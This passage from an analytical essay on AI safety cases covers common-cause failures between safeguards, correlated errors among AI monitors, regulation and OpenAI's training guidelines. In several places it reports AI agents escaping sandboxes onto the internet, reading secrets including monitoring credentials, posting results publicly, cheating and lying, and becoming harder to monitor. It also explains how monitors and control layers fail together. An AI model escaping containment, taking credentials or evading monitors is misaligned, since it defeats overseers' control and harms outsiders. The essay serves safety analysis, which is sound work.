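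The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI permanently. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital planning for a sudden failure, because its doctors would have used the AI the day before, and an average over the following months wouldn't show how they performed on the first morning.

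In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning and treated the Polish result as a signal from a single study that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right, so a safety case can't assume either that doctors lose their skills or that they keep them. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI, which a hospital can do by switching the AI off on some days, as the Polish centres did.

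Such measurements need large samples. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it. A large centre could collect these for its doctors as a group, but not for each doctor. For rarer tasks, such as taking over from an agent that runs a power grid, realistic drills are probably the only source of evidence, and operators have to hold them often enough to give the people who would take over some practice.

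### What nobody can reverse

Some harms, most clearly death, have no recovery time because nobody can restore what was lost. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash that killed her in Tempe, but compensating her relatives did not undo her death. If a safety case lists compensation as the recovery measure for a fatal hazard, a reviewer should treat the harm as unrecoverable.

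A company can replace a leaked password, but not a patient's leaked medical history. Deleting the message that contained the history keeps new readers from seeing it but doesn't affect people who have already read it. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi don't allow an operator to move a disclosure into a milder class because a backup exists. Useful information can also spread before anyone tries to withdraw it. For example, OpenAI took down the results that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but others had already used them.

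Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. A bank may be able to recall a transfer on the same day but not after the recipient has withdrawn the money, and a deleted file may stay in a recycling folder for 30 days and then disappear. A recovery claim for such an action needs to state how long the action stays reversible, and the operator has to be able to respond within that time.

AI models are hardest to restore after the developer has released their weights. While a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can block a user, limit how often people call the model, disable a feature, return to an earlier version or shut the model down. Neilon notes that these tools barely work, or don't work at all, once the weights are public. The ChatGPT rollback took only a day because every conversation went through OpenAI's servers. If thousands of people had been running the model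 on their own computers, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked them to install it, but anyone who preferred the old one could have kept using it.

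## What the four claims prove together

Any safeguard can fail, so most safety cases rely on several. Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent renew repeat prescriptions. A program compares each dose with the patient's weight, and a pharmacist then checks the prescription. Suppose also that each check misses one dangerous dose in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one miss in 10,000, but this is valid only if the pharmacist catches the doses the program misses as reliably as she catches the others.

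### Misses with a common cause

In the simplest common-cause model, which engineers call the beta-factor model, a fixed share of each safeguard's misses comes from something that defeats both safeguards at once. The other misses are independent. If the share is 10%, a dangerous dose gets past both checks with probability

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

That is about one in 925, nearly eleven times the rate that simple multiplication gives. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so the clinic would do better to look for the shared weakness than to hire a second pharmacist. A third check with the same miss rate and the same weakness would improve the result only to about one in 1,000, whereas halving the common share to 5% would improve it to about one in 1,700.

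The 10% common share is often a guess, but the clinic could measure it by giving the pharmacist the dangerous doses that the program has missed. She would miss one in 100 of these if the checks were independent, and about 11 in 100 if the common share were 10%. By the rule of three, she would have to check about 300 such doses without a miss to show that her miss rate is at most one in 100. Since the program misses only one in 100, the clinic would have to run about 30,000 dangerous test doses through it to find those 300. Testing each check separately to the same standard takes only 300 doses, so a clinic may be tempted to do that and assume the checks are independent.

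### Which layers count

Chemical engineers deal with this problem through layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that the CCPS set out in a 2001 book. Its purpose, as *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) explains, is to determine whether a plant has enough independent layers to meet the operator's risk tolerance. The analyst considers one cause and one consequence at a time. According to AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, she estimates how often the cause arises, how likely each layer is to fail and how severe the consequence would be. If the clinic's agent proposes a dangerous dose ten times a year, the calculation is

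10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one dangerous dose reaching a patient every 1,000 years. If the clinic will tolerate only one in 10,000 years, it needs another layer that fails at most one time in ten.

A safeguard has to meet three conditions before the analyst may count it, which The Petro Solutions' *Rules for Independent Protection Layer IPL* spells out:

- It is effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed.
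- It is independent of the event that started the trouble, and of the components of every other layer already counted.
- It is auditable, meaning that somebody can verify that it prevents the harm and fails as rarely as the analyst assumed.

If the pharmacist reads the agent's summary of the patient's history instead of the history itself, her check is not independent, because an agent that has confused two patients will give her a summary that fits the wrong dose. The third condition, auditability, excludes even a good filter if the clinic's AI vendor runs it and won't let the clinic test it. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* notes that analysts normally settle effectiveness and independence during the analysis but often ignore auditability until someone has to carry out an audit, which may never happen.

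Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common, and that the same safeguard may count in one scenario but not in another. Both of the clinic's checks count when the agent miscalculates a dose. But if somebody enters a patient's weight wrongly once every two years, and the agent calculates a dangerous dose from it, neither check counts, because the program and the pharmacist use the same wrong weight. Dangerous doses then reach patients about once every two years, and the 1,000-year figure for miscalculations hardly affects the overall rate.

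According to *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*, the answer is only an order-of-magnitude estimate even when analysts follow the rules, and the qualitative judgement of an experienced team is still the best method for most scenarios. The estimate is probably rougher for AI, because an AI monitor may miss far more once an attacker has learned what it overlooks, whereas studying a valve doesn't make it fail more often.

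### A complex system with a simple backup

Programs that separate teams have written still tend to fail on the same cases. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this by differences in difficulty. Suppose that one dangerous dose in ten is hard to recognise, and that each of the clinic's checks misses a tenth of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each check then misses one in 100 overall. Even if the two checks fail independently on the hard doses, both miss

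0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000, ten times the product of their overall rates. In general, the joint failure rate is that product plus the covariance of the two difficulties, a measure of how far the same cases are hard for both. Assessors who know only the two failure rates can't calculate it.

Littlewood and Rushby proved a more useful result for one design. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might reasonably have claimed that its design had no faults.

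Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails when the plant needs it, and pB the probability that B's design contains any fault that could make it fail. The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
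3. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and is the same on every demand. For someone who already knows pA, it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.
4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most pA × pB.

The third step doesn't work for two channels that are merely reliable. If one fails, the case is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too.

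Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and doubt about one can raise doubt about the other. If A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for anything that could defeat both, so the bound becomes roughly C + pA × pB. With C at one in 100,000, pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the system fails on at most about one demand in 50,000. If better evidence brought both pA and pB down to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over one in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than one in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

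A later method doesn't require the assessors' doubts to be independent. Assessors multiply the two bounds and add their doubts about each. If they are 95% sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for pB, they can be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

The result applies only where the system has at least one guaranteed safe state, as *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* points out. A single fault in B refutes the claim that B is perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which may fail, but only extremely rarely.

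A short program that rejects any dose above a fixed maximum can serve as B, but an AI monitor can't, because nobody can credibly claim that a large neural network will never miss anything. With such a program, the clinic could multiply the agent's rate of excessive doses by the probability that the program contains a fault. The program wouldn't stop a normal dose of a drug to which the patient is allergic, so B can be perfect only with respect to excessive doses.

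In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), similarly argues that companies should treat AI models like employees who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and surround them with deterministic systems whose limits the company can test. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such systems, but Littlewood and Rushby's proof gives an independent reason to prefer a simple, checkable layer to a second complex one.

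### Causes that AI safeguards share

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The two have usually learned from similar text by similar methods, so they may have the same blind spots. Several groups have used multiple-choice tests to measure how much models' errors overlap.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 failed on about one question in 62. If each had independently failed on half the questions, all 15 would have failed on about one in 33,000.

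A company that uses several models as monitors can investigate whenever any of them raises an alert, instead of taking a vote. This lets it catch a problem that only one model detects, but it also has to deal with every model's false alarms.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers across much larger sets of models, and more agreement among the more accurate models. A developer who uses the most capable model available as a monitor may therefore get one that shares more of the monitored model's errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, though they didn't always choose the same wrong answer.

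Some of these shared failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, and an exam question is quite different from an agent concealing sabotage. The figures are a good reason not to assume that two models fail independently, but a drafter can't use 87% as the common share for a monitor. To find that share, she would have to measure how often the monitor misses the dangerous actions that got past the other safeguards.

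Progress in AI can weaken several safeguards at once. More capable models are better at getting out of sandboxes and, as OpenAI has found, harder to monitor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks they may do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If so, three monitors that all read a model's written reasoning would get worse together. Network logs are more independent evidence because the model doesn't write them.

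Shared credentials and services are a more ordinary common cause of failure. In the Hugging Face incident, one weak package server undermined the agents' isolation from one another and the internet. The agents later read secrets that included credentials for a monitoring tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

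Operators can also switch off several safeguards together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face incident ran with reduced safeguards. The network isolation was also weaker than the tests assumed, according to Lorica's *The model may not be your biggest risk* (2026). Turning off the filters may have been sensible if the isolation was sound, but it left the tests dependent on that isolation.

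If the clinic's two checks are both off 1% of the time, perhaps during maintenance, about one in 99 dangerous doses gets through, even if the checks are fully independent the rest of the time.

An update that reaches every copy of a system at once has the same effect, as happened when the refund shop's agent and its check received the same faulty policy. If the shop had updated the check a week after the agent, the old policy in the check would have conflicted with the new one in the agent.

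A drafter can find many of these causes by listing, for each safeguard, which model and data it uses, whose credentials it runs on, who can switch it off and where its updates come from. Any answer that two or more safeguards share is a possible common cause.

### When one claim can replace another

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent makes 100 wrong bookings a year. Each costs £300, and the agency recovers half of that, so it loses £15,000 a year. It could halve this loss by preventing half the errors, by halving the cost of each, or by recovering 75% instead of 50%. For small, frequent, reversible losses, the claims can replace one another, so the agency can choose whichever improvement is cheapest.

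For other harms they can't:

| Harm | Prevention | Detection | Bounding | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hotel booking | Reduces the number | Works if staff notice before the trip | A spending cap limits the loss | A refund restores most of it |
| Leaked medical history | Essential | May stop further leaks | Limits how many patients it affects | None once somebody has read it |
| Fatal overdose | Essential | Works only while treatment is still possible | Even one death is too many | None |

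Recovery can't compensate for weak prevention when the harm is irreversible. A bound helps only if the people responsible would accept the largest total harm it allows. For example, a clinic might be able to perfectly enforce a limit of three dangerous doses a week, but it shouldn't rely on that limit.

Detection doesn't help if the harm happens faster than the response. Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. An agent can send out a password much faster than that. The decision may also take far longer than the stop. When an OpenAI model in training escaped onto the internet on 20 September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the company stopped the job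 two and a half hours later, but its wording leaves unclear whether that time runs from the escape or from the start of the review. A 35-second stop would have shortened this delay very little unless a person or an automatic rule had also decided sooner to stop the job.

Detection also supports the bounding and recovery claims, because an hourly cap and a backup both depend on somebody noticing the failure in time. If the clinic's monitor fails silently for a month, the claims about detection, bounding and recovery may all fail. Presenting them as three independent safeguards overstates the protection, because all three rely on the same monitor.

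The same problem can arise in an outside assessment. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research, one of the groups assessing OpenAI's models, will examine: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, strong tests do not elicit subversion, models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Finding no attempts during internal use is reassuring only if attempts would have been detectable.

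### Safeguards that work against each other

Stopping can cause harm. A driverless taxi that halts because of a sensor fault may leave its passenger on a level crossing, and a Cruise car further injured a pedestrian by carrying out a manoeuvre that was meant to be safe.

Suppose an AI system controls insulin pumps and would give a dangerous overdose on one patient-day in 10,000. An automatic stop already catches 99% of these. A second stop that caught all the rest would prevent one overdose per million patient-days. But if it also stopped a pump falsely on one patient-day in 1,000, and one false stop in 100 put a patient in hospital for lack of insulin, it would cause ten hospital admissions per million patient-days. Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from false stops in their calculation of risk. A missed stop does harm only in a real emergency, which may be rare, but a false stop can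 happen at any time.

Measures against false alarms can suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The one it chose could not send its commands. A separate device also monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false warnings from this less accurate device. A flaw in how the aircraft judged the computers' health therefore defeated both the pumping and the warning.

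Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check the safety of the whole system, such as whether every engine has fuel, rather than whether each component meets its specification, because the specification may be wrong. The refund shop's check had this weakness because it relied on the faulty policy.

When a monitor sends OpenAI's Control Room the identifier of a suspicious job, the software refuses that job's next request for output from a model. OpenAI also designed it to refuse all the requests it controls if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026). This is a good choice for research, where an interruption mainly wastes time and money, but in a hospital the same rule could cut off a thousand insulin pumps at once.

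Reliance on recovery can weaken prevention, because people who expect to undo mistakes have less reason to avoid them. Suppose the travel agency raises its recovery rate to 75% and then drops a test it now thinks unnecessary. If wrong bookings rise from 100 to 300 a year, it loses £22,500, more than it lost before the improvement. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows that a program has already checked every dose may read less carefully. Her miss rate must therefore be measured in tests where she believes the program is running.

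### OpenAI's layers from training to release

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 describes four layers: alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend; security and isolation; safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions; and monitoring with a response. The company relies on different layers at different stages, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
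|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External use | Members of the public and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A model still in research has not finished its safety training, and OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It therefore keeps frontier models off the live internet with sandboxes, virtual machines and a boundary around the whole network, and it has groups of its strongest models try to break out.

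OpenAI employees who use a model internally need it to work with the internet, Slack and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and how easy its behaviour is to monitor, partly by replaying recorded coding sessions. Before public release, it runs more tests, brings in outside testers for the most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, it also investigates suspicious patterns across accounts and restricts some cyber and biological capabilities to approved users.

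The safety case therefore relies more on alignment, largely because the model could not do its job in isolation. This is unavoidable if anyone is to use the model, but it makes the evidence available at the time of that shift crucial. The tests are relevant evidence, though OpenAI's earlier tests did not capture how its long-running model would misbehave. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, is also sceptical. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, his host summarises his lectures (Christiano, 2026) as saying that none of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie can yet be relied on.

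The best evidence in OpenAI's post for the layers is the escape of 20 September, when monitoring caught an isolation failure. The escape also shows a limit of the isolation, since a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses was enough to let an agent query an outside chatbot. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers. This is the right kind of repair because the same mistake in one layer should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

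To combine the layers in a calculation, however, an outsider would need to know how often each one fails and how often monitoring misses the escapes that get past isolation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. One guideline is to store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, so that an escaped agent could not destroy the evidence.

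### Whether layers hide weak evidence

A long list of safeguards can make a weak case look strong. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards and guesses, with no other evidence, that each stops half of all failures. If the safeguards were independent, together they would miss only one failure in 1,024. If 10% of each safeguard's misses were shared by all ten, they would miss about one in 20. Both figures depend on the untested guess of one half. A long list may also make people careless, since each team can assume that another layer will catch what its own misses.

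Dividing a system among reviewers can leave the same gap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's four outside assessors have separate tasks, such as analysing models during training or examining its alignment tests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI expects to deepen the access over time. An assessor who sees only one layer could easily miss a common cause, because it often lies between two teams. The agents' message board is an example, since one team at OpenAI knew about it and the leaders of the July response did not.

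The objection is mainly about how much credit layers deserve in the calculation, since a developer can build a safeguard without counting it. Layers often help. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which combining different versions of a program made it considerably more reliable on average. They also cite the Airbus flight control systems, whose diverse software had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. But the same experiments showed that such versions don't fail independently, so the benefit for a particular system is hard to estimate.

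A drafter can limit the credit given for combining layers by recalculating the result with each layer removed. If the case fails without one layer, that layer needs evidence strong enough to support the conclusion alone. She can also set a floor on the failure rate claimed for any combination of layers. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly reject claims, for any system, of fewer than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. AI developers have much less experience of how their safeguards fail together, so a sensible floor for them would be considerably higher.

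If the clinic has tested its two checks only separately, it knows that the program and the pharmacist each miss at most one dangerous dose in 100. Both could be missing the same doses, so the clinic can claim only that the two checks together miss at most one in 100, not one in 10,000 or even one in 925.

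## What regulators and reviewers ask for

The clinic also has to satisfy its regulator. The rules for medicine, driving and general-purpose AI differ considerably, and few of them require all four claims.

### Medicine

In England, two NHS standards would apply to the clinic's agent. DCB0129 covers the company that makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses it. The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that organisations using health software in the NHS must comply with DCB0160, and that buyers routinely check that the manufacturer has complied with DCB0129.

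The vendor and the clinic therefore each write a safety case. The vendor can test how often the agent proposes a dangerous dose, but only the clinic can find out how carefully its pharmacist reads at the end of a long shift. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a log of hazards, and judges the severity and likelihood of harm from each hazard. The likelihood judgement amounts to a prevention claim, although it is usually a category such as "low" instead of a rate. Both must also record and deal with safety incidents once the system is in use, but the standards set no deadline for noticing them. The standards also don't require a limit on total harm, and a safety case covers recovery only if the clinic uses it to control a particular hazard.

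NHS England is revising both standards. It held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that one reason is that developers have moved away from "waterfall" projects, in which they finish each stage before starting the next. A safety case written once at the end of such a project doesn't suit software that changes every month.

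Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the software changes described in it without applying again.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new scanners if each new version still finds at least 92% of the cases in a fixed test set. If the company wanted the software to look for lung cancer as well, it would have to go back to the FDA. Because test results apply only to the version tested, the plan sets out in advance which changes are allowed and what evidence each one needs. The plan is optional, however, and the FDA's detailed advice on its contents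 is non-binding guidance.

US manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that occur after release, usually within 30 days of learning about them. An X-ray model that gradually missed more cases of pneumonia might never trigger such a report, because doctors might not connect any particular death with the software. Regular checks of the model's accuracy could reveal the decline. The FDA encouraged such checks in draft guidance in January 2025 and can require them for a particular device, but no general rule requires them for all AI devices.

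### Automated driving

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. The company has to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe, and the standard lists many things the argument should address, including hazards, maintenance, and how the vehicle responds to its own faults. The company also has to keep checking the argument against what happens on the road. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a list of road tests.

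Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is more demanding than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, which doesn't directly show how its cars compare with careful drivers.

The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and allows it to suspend an authorisation and order companies to redress harm. Most of this has yet to take effect, since the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

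UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the car asks the driver to take over and she doesn't respond, it must start bringing itself to a safe stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. This gives her time to look up and understand the traffic, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe warned its operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

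A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving in general and require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026, and it could come into force in early 2027 at the earliest.

### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

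A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to write a report on each covered model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, although the Act doesn't require one. The code also gives companies two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

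These deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after they first reached Hugging Face's secrets. If the five-day deadline had applied, a report five days after OpenAI made that link would still have been on time. A company that never noticed the break-in would not have missed the deadline, so a reporting duty does little to support a detection claim.

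California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

The California law lets developers decide much of what their frameworks contain. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies some reason to promise little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code. It covers released models, and covers internal use only where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said that its older Preparedness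 Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks and included practices beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). A reviewer who read only the *Frontier Governance Framework* would therefore miss part of the company's argument.

### The missing limit on total harm

The table shows how the rules treat each claim. "Required" means someone must address the matter, though often without having to give a rate, a deadline or an amount.

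| Rules | Prevention | Detection | Bounding | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| NHS standards | Required for each hazard | Required, with no deadline | Omitted | Only as a control for a hazard |
| FDA rules | Required | Incident reports required; regular accuracy checks mostly encouraged | Omitted | The FDA can order recalls |
| **Automated driving** | | | | |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Required | Required | Omitted | Safe response to faults required |
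| UK Act (mostly not yet in force) | Required | Government must monitor performance | Omitted | Government can order redress |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Required | Required, with some deadlines in seconds | Speed limit, but no limit on total harm | Safe stop required |
| **General-purpose models** | | | | |
| EU AI Act and code | Required | Incident reports required; the code adds deadlines | Omitted; the code suggests staged access | Commission can seek a model's withdrawal |
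| California law | Required, mostly on the developer's own terms | Incident reports required | Omitted | Incident response required, but not restoration |

None of these rules requires a limit on total harm. The SEC's market access rule comes much closer, but brokers can count the dollars in an order before sending it, whereas a hospital can't count injuries in advance. Any regulator who set a permitted number of deaths would also face obvious objections.

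For AI agents that spend money or use other people's computers, the omission is harder to justify. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) suggests that some interference with outsiders during training might be acceptable if the damage was well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but it treats potentially unlimited damage as a very different case. A regulator could address the first case by requiring a financial cap and enough insurance to cover it. A cap is least useful in the second case, because the worst outcomes may far exceed what the company could compensate.

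In late September 2026, thezvi reports, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until the company has guardrails approved by a third party. If the court granted this, it would still need to decide what the third party should look for.

### How a case stays current

The clinic could give its safety case an expiry date, say a year after approval, but the vendor might replace the model in the second month, so the clinic also needs to state conditions under which the case lapses. These might be that the vendor changes the model, the agent starts handling a new class of drug, or the pharmacist has more than 200 prescriptions a day to check. Somebody must be responsible for noticing each of these, and the first condition only works if the vendor announces its updates.

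Signatories to the EU code agree to state when their justification would fail, and to update a model's report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. They generally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

Some conditions need continuous measurement. UL 4600 calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each one has a threshold, and crossing it casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case. An indicator is more specific than a dashboard showing that the system is "healthy", because the company has decided beforehand which claim a bad reading would undermine.

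Suppose the clinic sends 50 dangerous test prescriptions a month through its checks and treats the one-in-100 claim as failed if three or more get through. If the true miss rate is one in 100, three or more will get through in 1.4% of months, or about once in six years. If the rate rises to one in ten, the clinic has an 89% chance of finding out in the first month. But if it doubles to two in 100, the chance is about 8% a month, and the clinic would take just over a year on average to find out.

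In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which change along with the system they cover. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted methods from self-driving cars for AI developers. In their proposal, software links each claim to the evidence and indicators behind it. When an indicator crosses its threshold, or someone replaces a piece of evidence, the software marks the claims that depend on it. People then decide whether to revise the argument, add a safeguard or stop using the system.

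The proposal uses a safety case template for a model's hacking ability as its example. If that case rests on the model failing certain tasks, a later success on one of them should raise doubts about every claim that depends on those failures. The software marks these claims, so reviewers don't have to reread hundreds of pages to find out what the new result affects. This doesn't help if the original argument left out a hazard, because there is no claim about it to mark. The example also couldn't show whether a company would heed the warnings.

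Developers have since adopted automatic pauses more visibly than software that tracks a safety case's argument. According to Help Net Security, by August 2026 OpenAI's rule on pausing activity after an unresolved alert covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones and tested its safeguards. It kept a significant number of Astra jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

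These pauses required real sacrifices, so they are better evidence of commitment than a promise to "review" a failed claim. They still need to be connected to the safety case's argument. If a monitor finds that one agent has reached the internet, the company has to know whether this refutes a claim about one sandbox or about every sandbox with the same design, because in the second case pausing a single job isn't enough.

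Pausing a deployed system also depends on having a tested fallback. If the clinic's indicator trips and nobody can renew 200 prescriptions by hand, staff will be under pressure to explain away the result.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI recommended structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover this stage of training, not internal or public use of a model. The company was still putting them into practice.

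The first of the technical part's three areas is alignment training, which mainly aims to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. The Indian Express describes AI agents and people reviewing the training data, and developers changing the graders (the programs that score a model's work) to penalise cheating. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, with thresholds that can block further progress.

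To test containment, OpenAI recommends doing a safety analysis and then using versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandboxes. This should avoid a problem the company had with its long-running model, whose sandbox had a good record only against less persistent earlier models. Testers should also attack any service the model could access, such as a stored copy of parts of the internet. The monitoring system should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

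Such a pause doesn't help if the person on call acknowledges the alert and then wrongly lets the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. Acknowledging an alert must therefore require more than pressing a button.

The operational rules deal with how people approve a run. The fullest account comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report:

- After the team has written its safety case, another staff member writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
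- Senior leaders then review the case. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
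- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately.

The last rule is closest to a dynamic safety case because it covers problems found anywhere, not only alerts from the run itself.

The written dissent looks particularly useful, because in the outside review of DeepMind's case, the most damaging finding came from people who set out to show that the system was unsafe. An employee who writes the dissent can see internal documents that those reviewers couldn't, although she may find it harder to tell a senior colleague that his flagship project should stop. The rule would be stronger if she didn't report to anyone who benefits from the run.

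Individual vetoes help if the leaders look for different problems. If three leaders each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judge independently, at least one will spot it seven times in eight. But if they all rely on the same summary and it omits the flaw, three vetoes are no better than one. Thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

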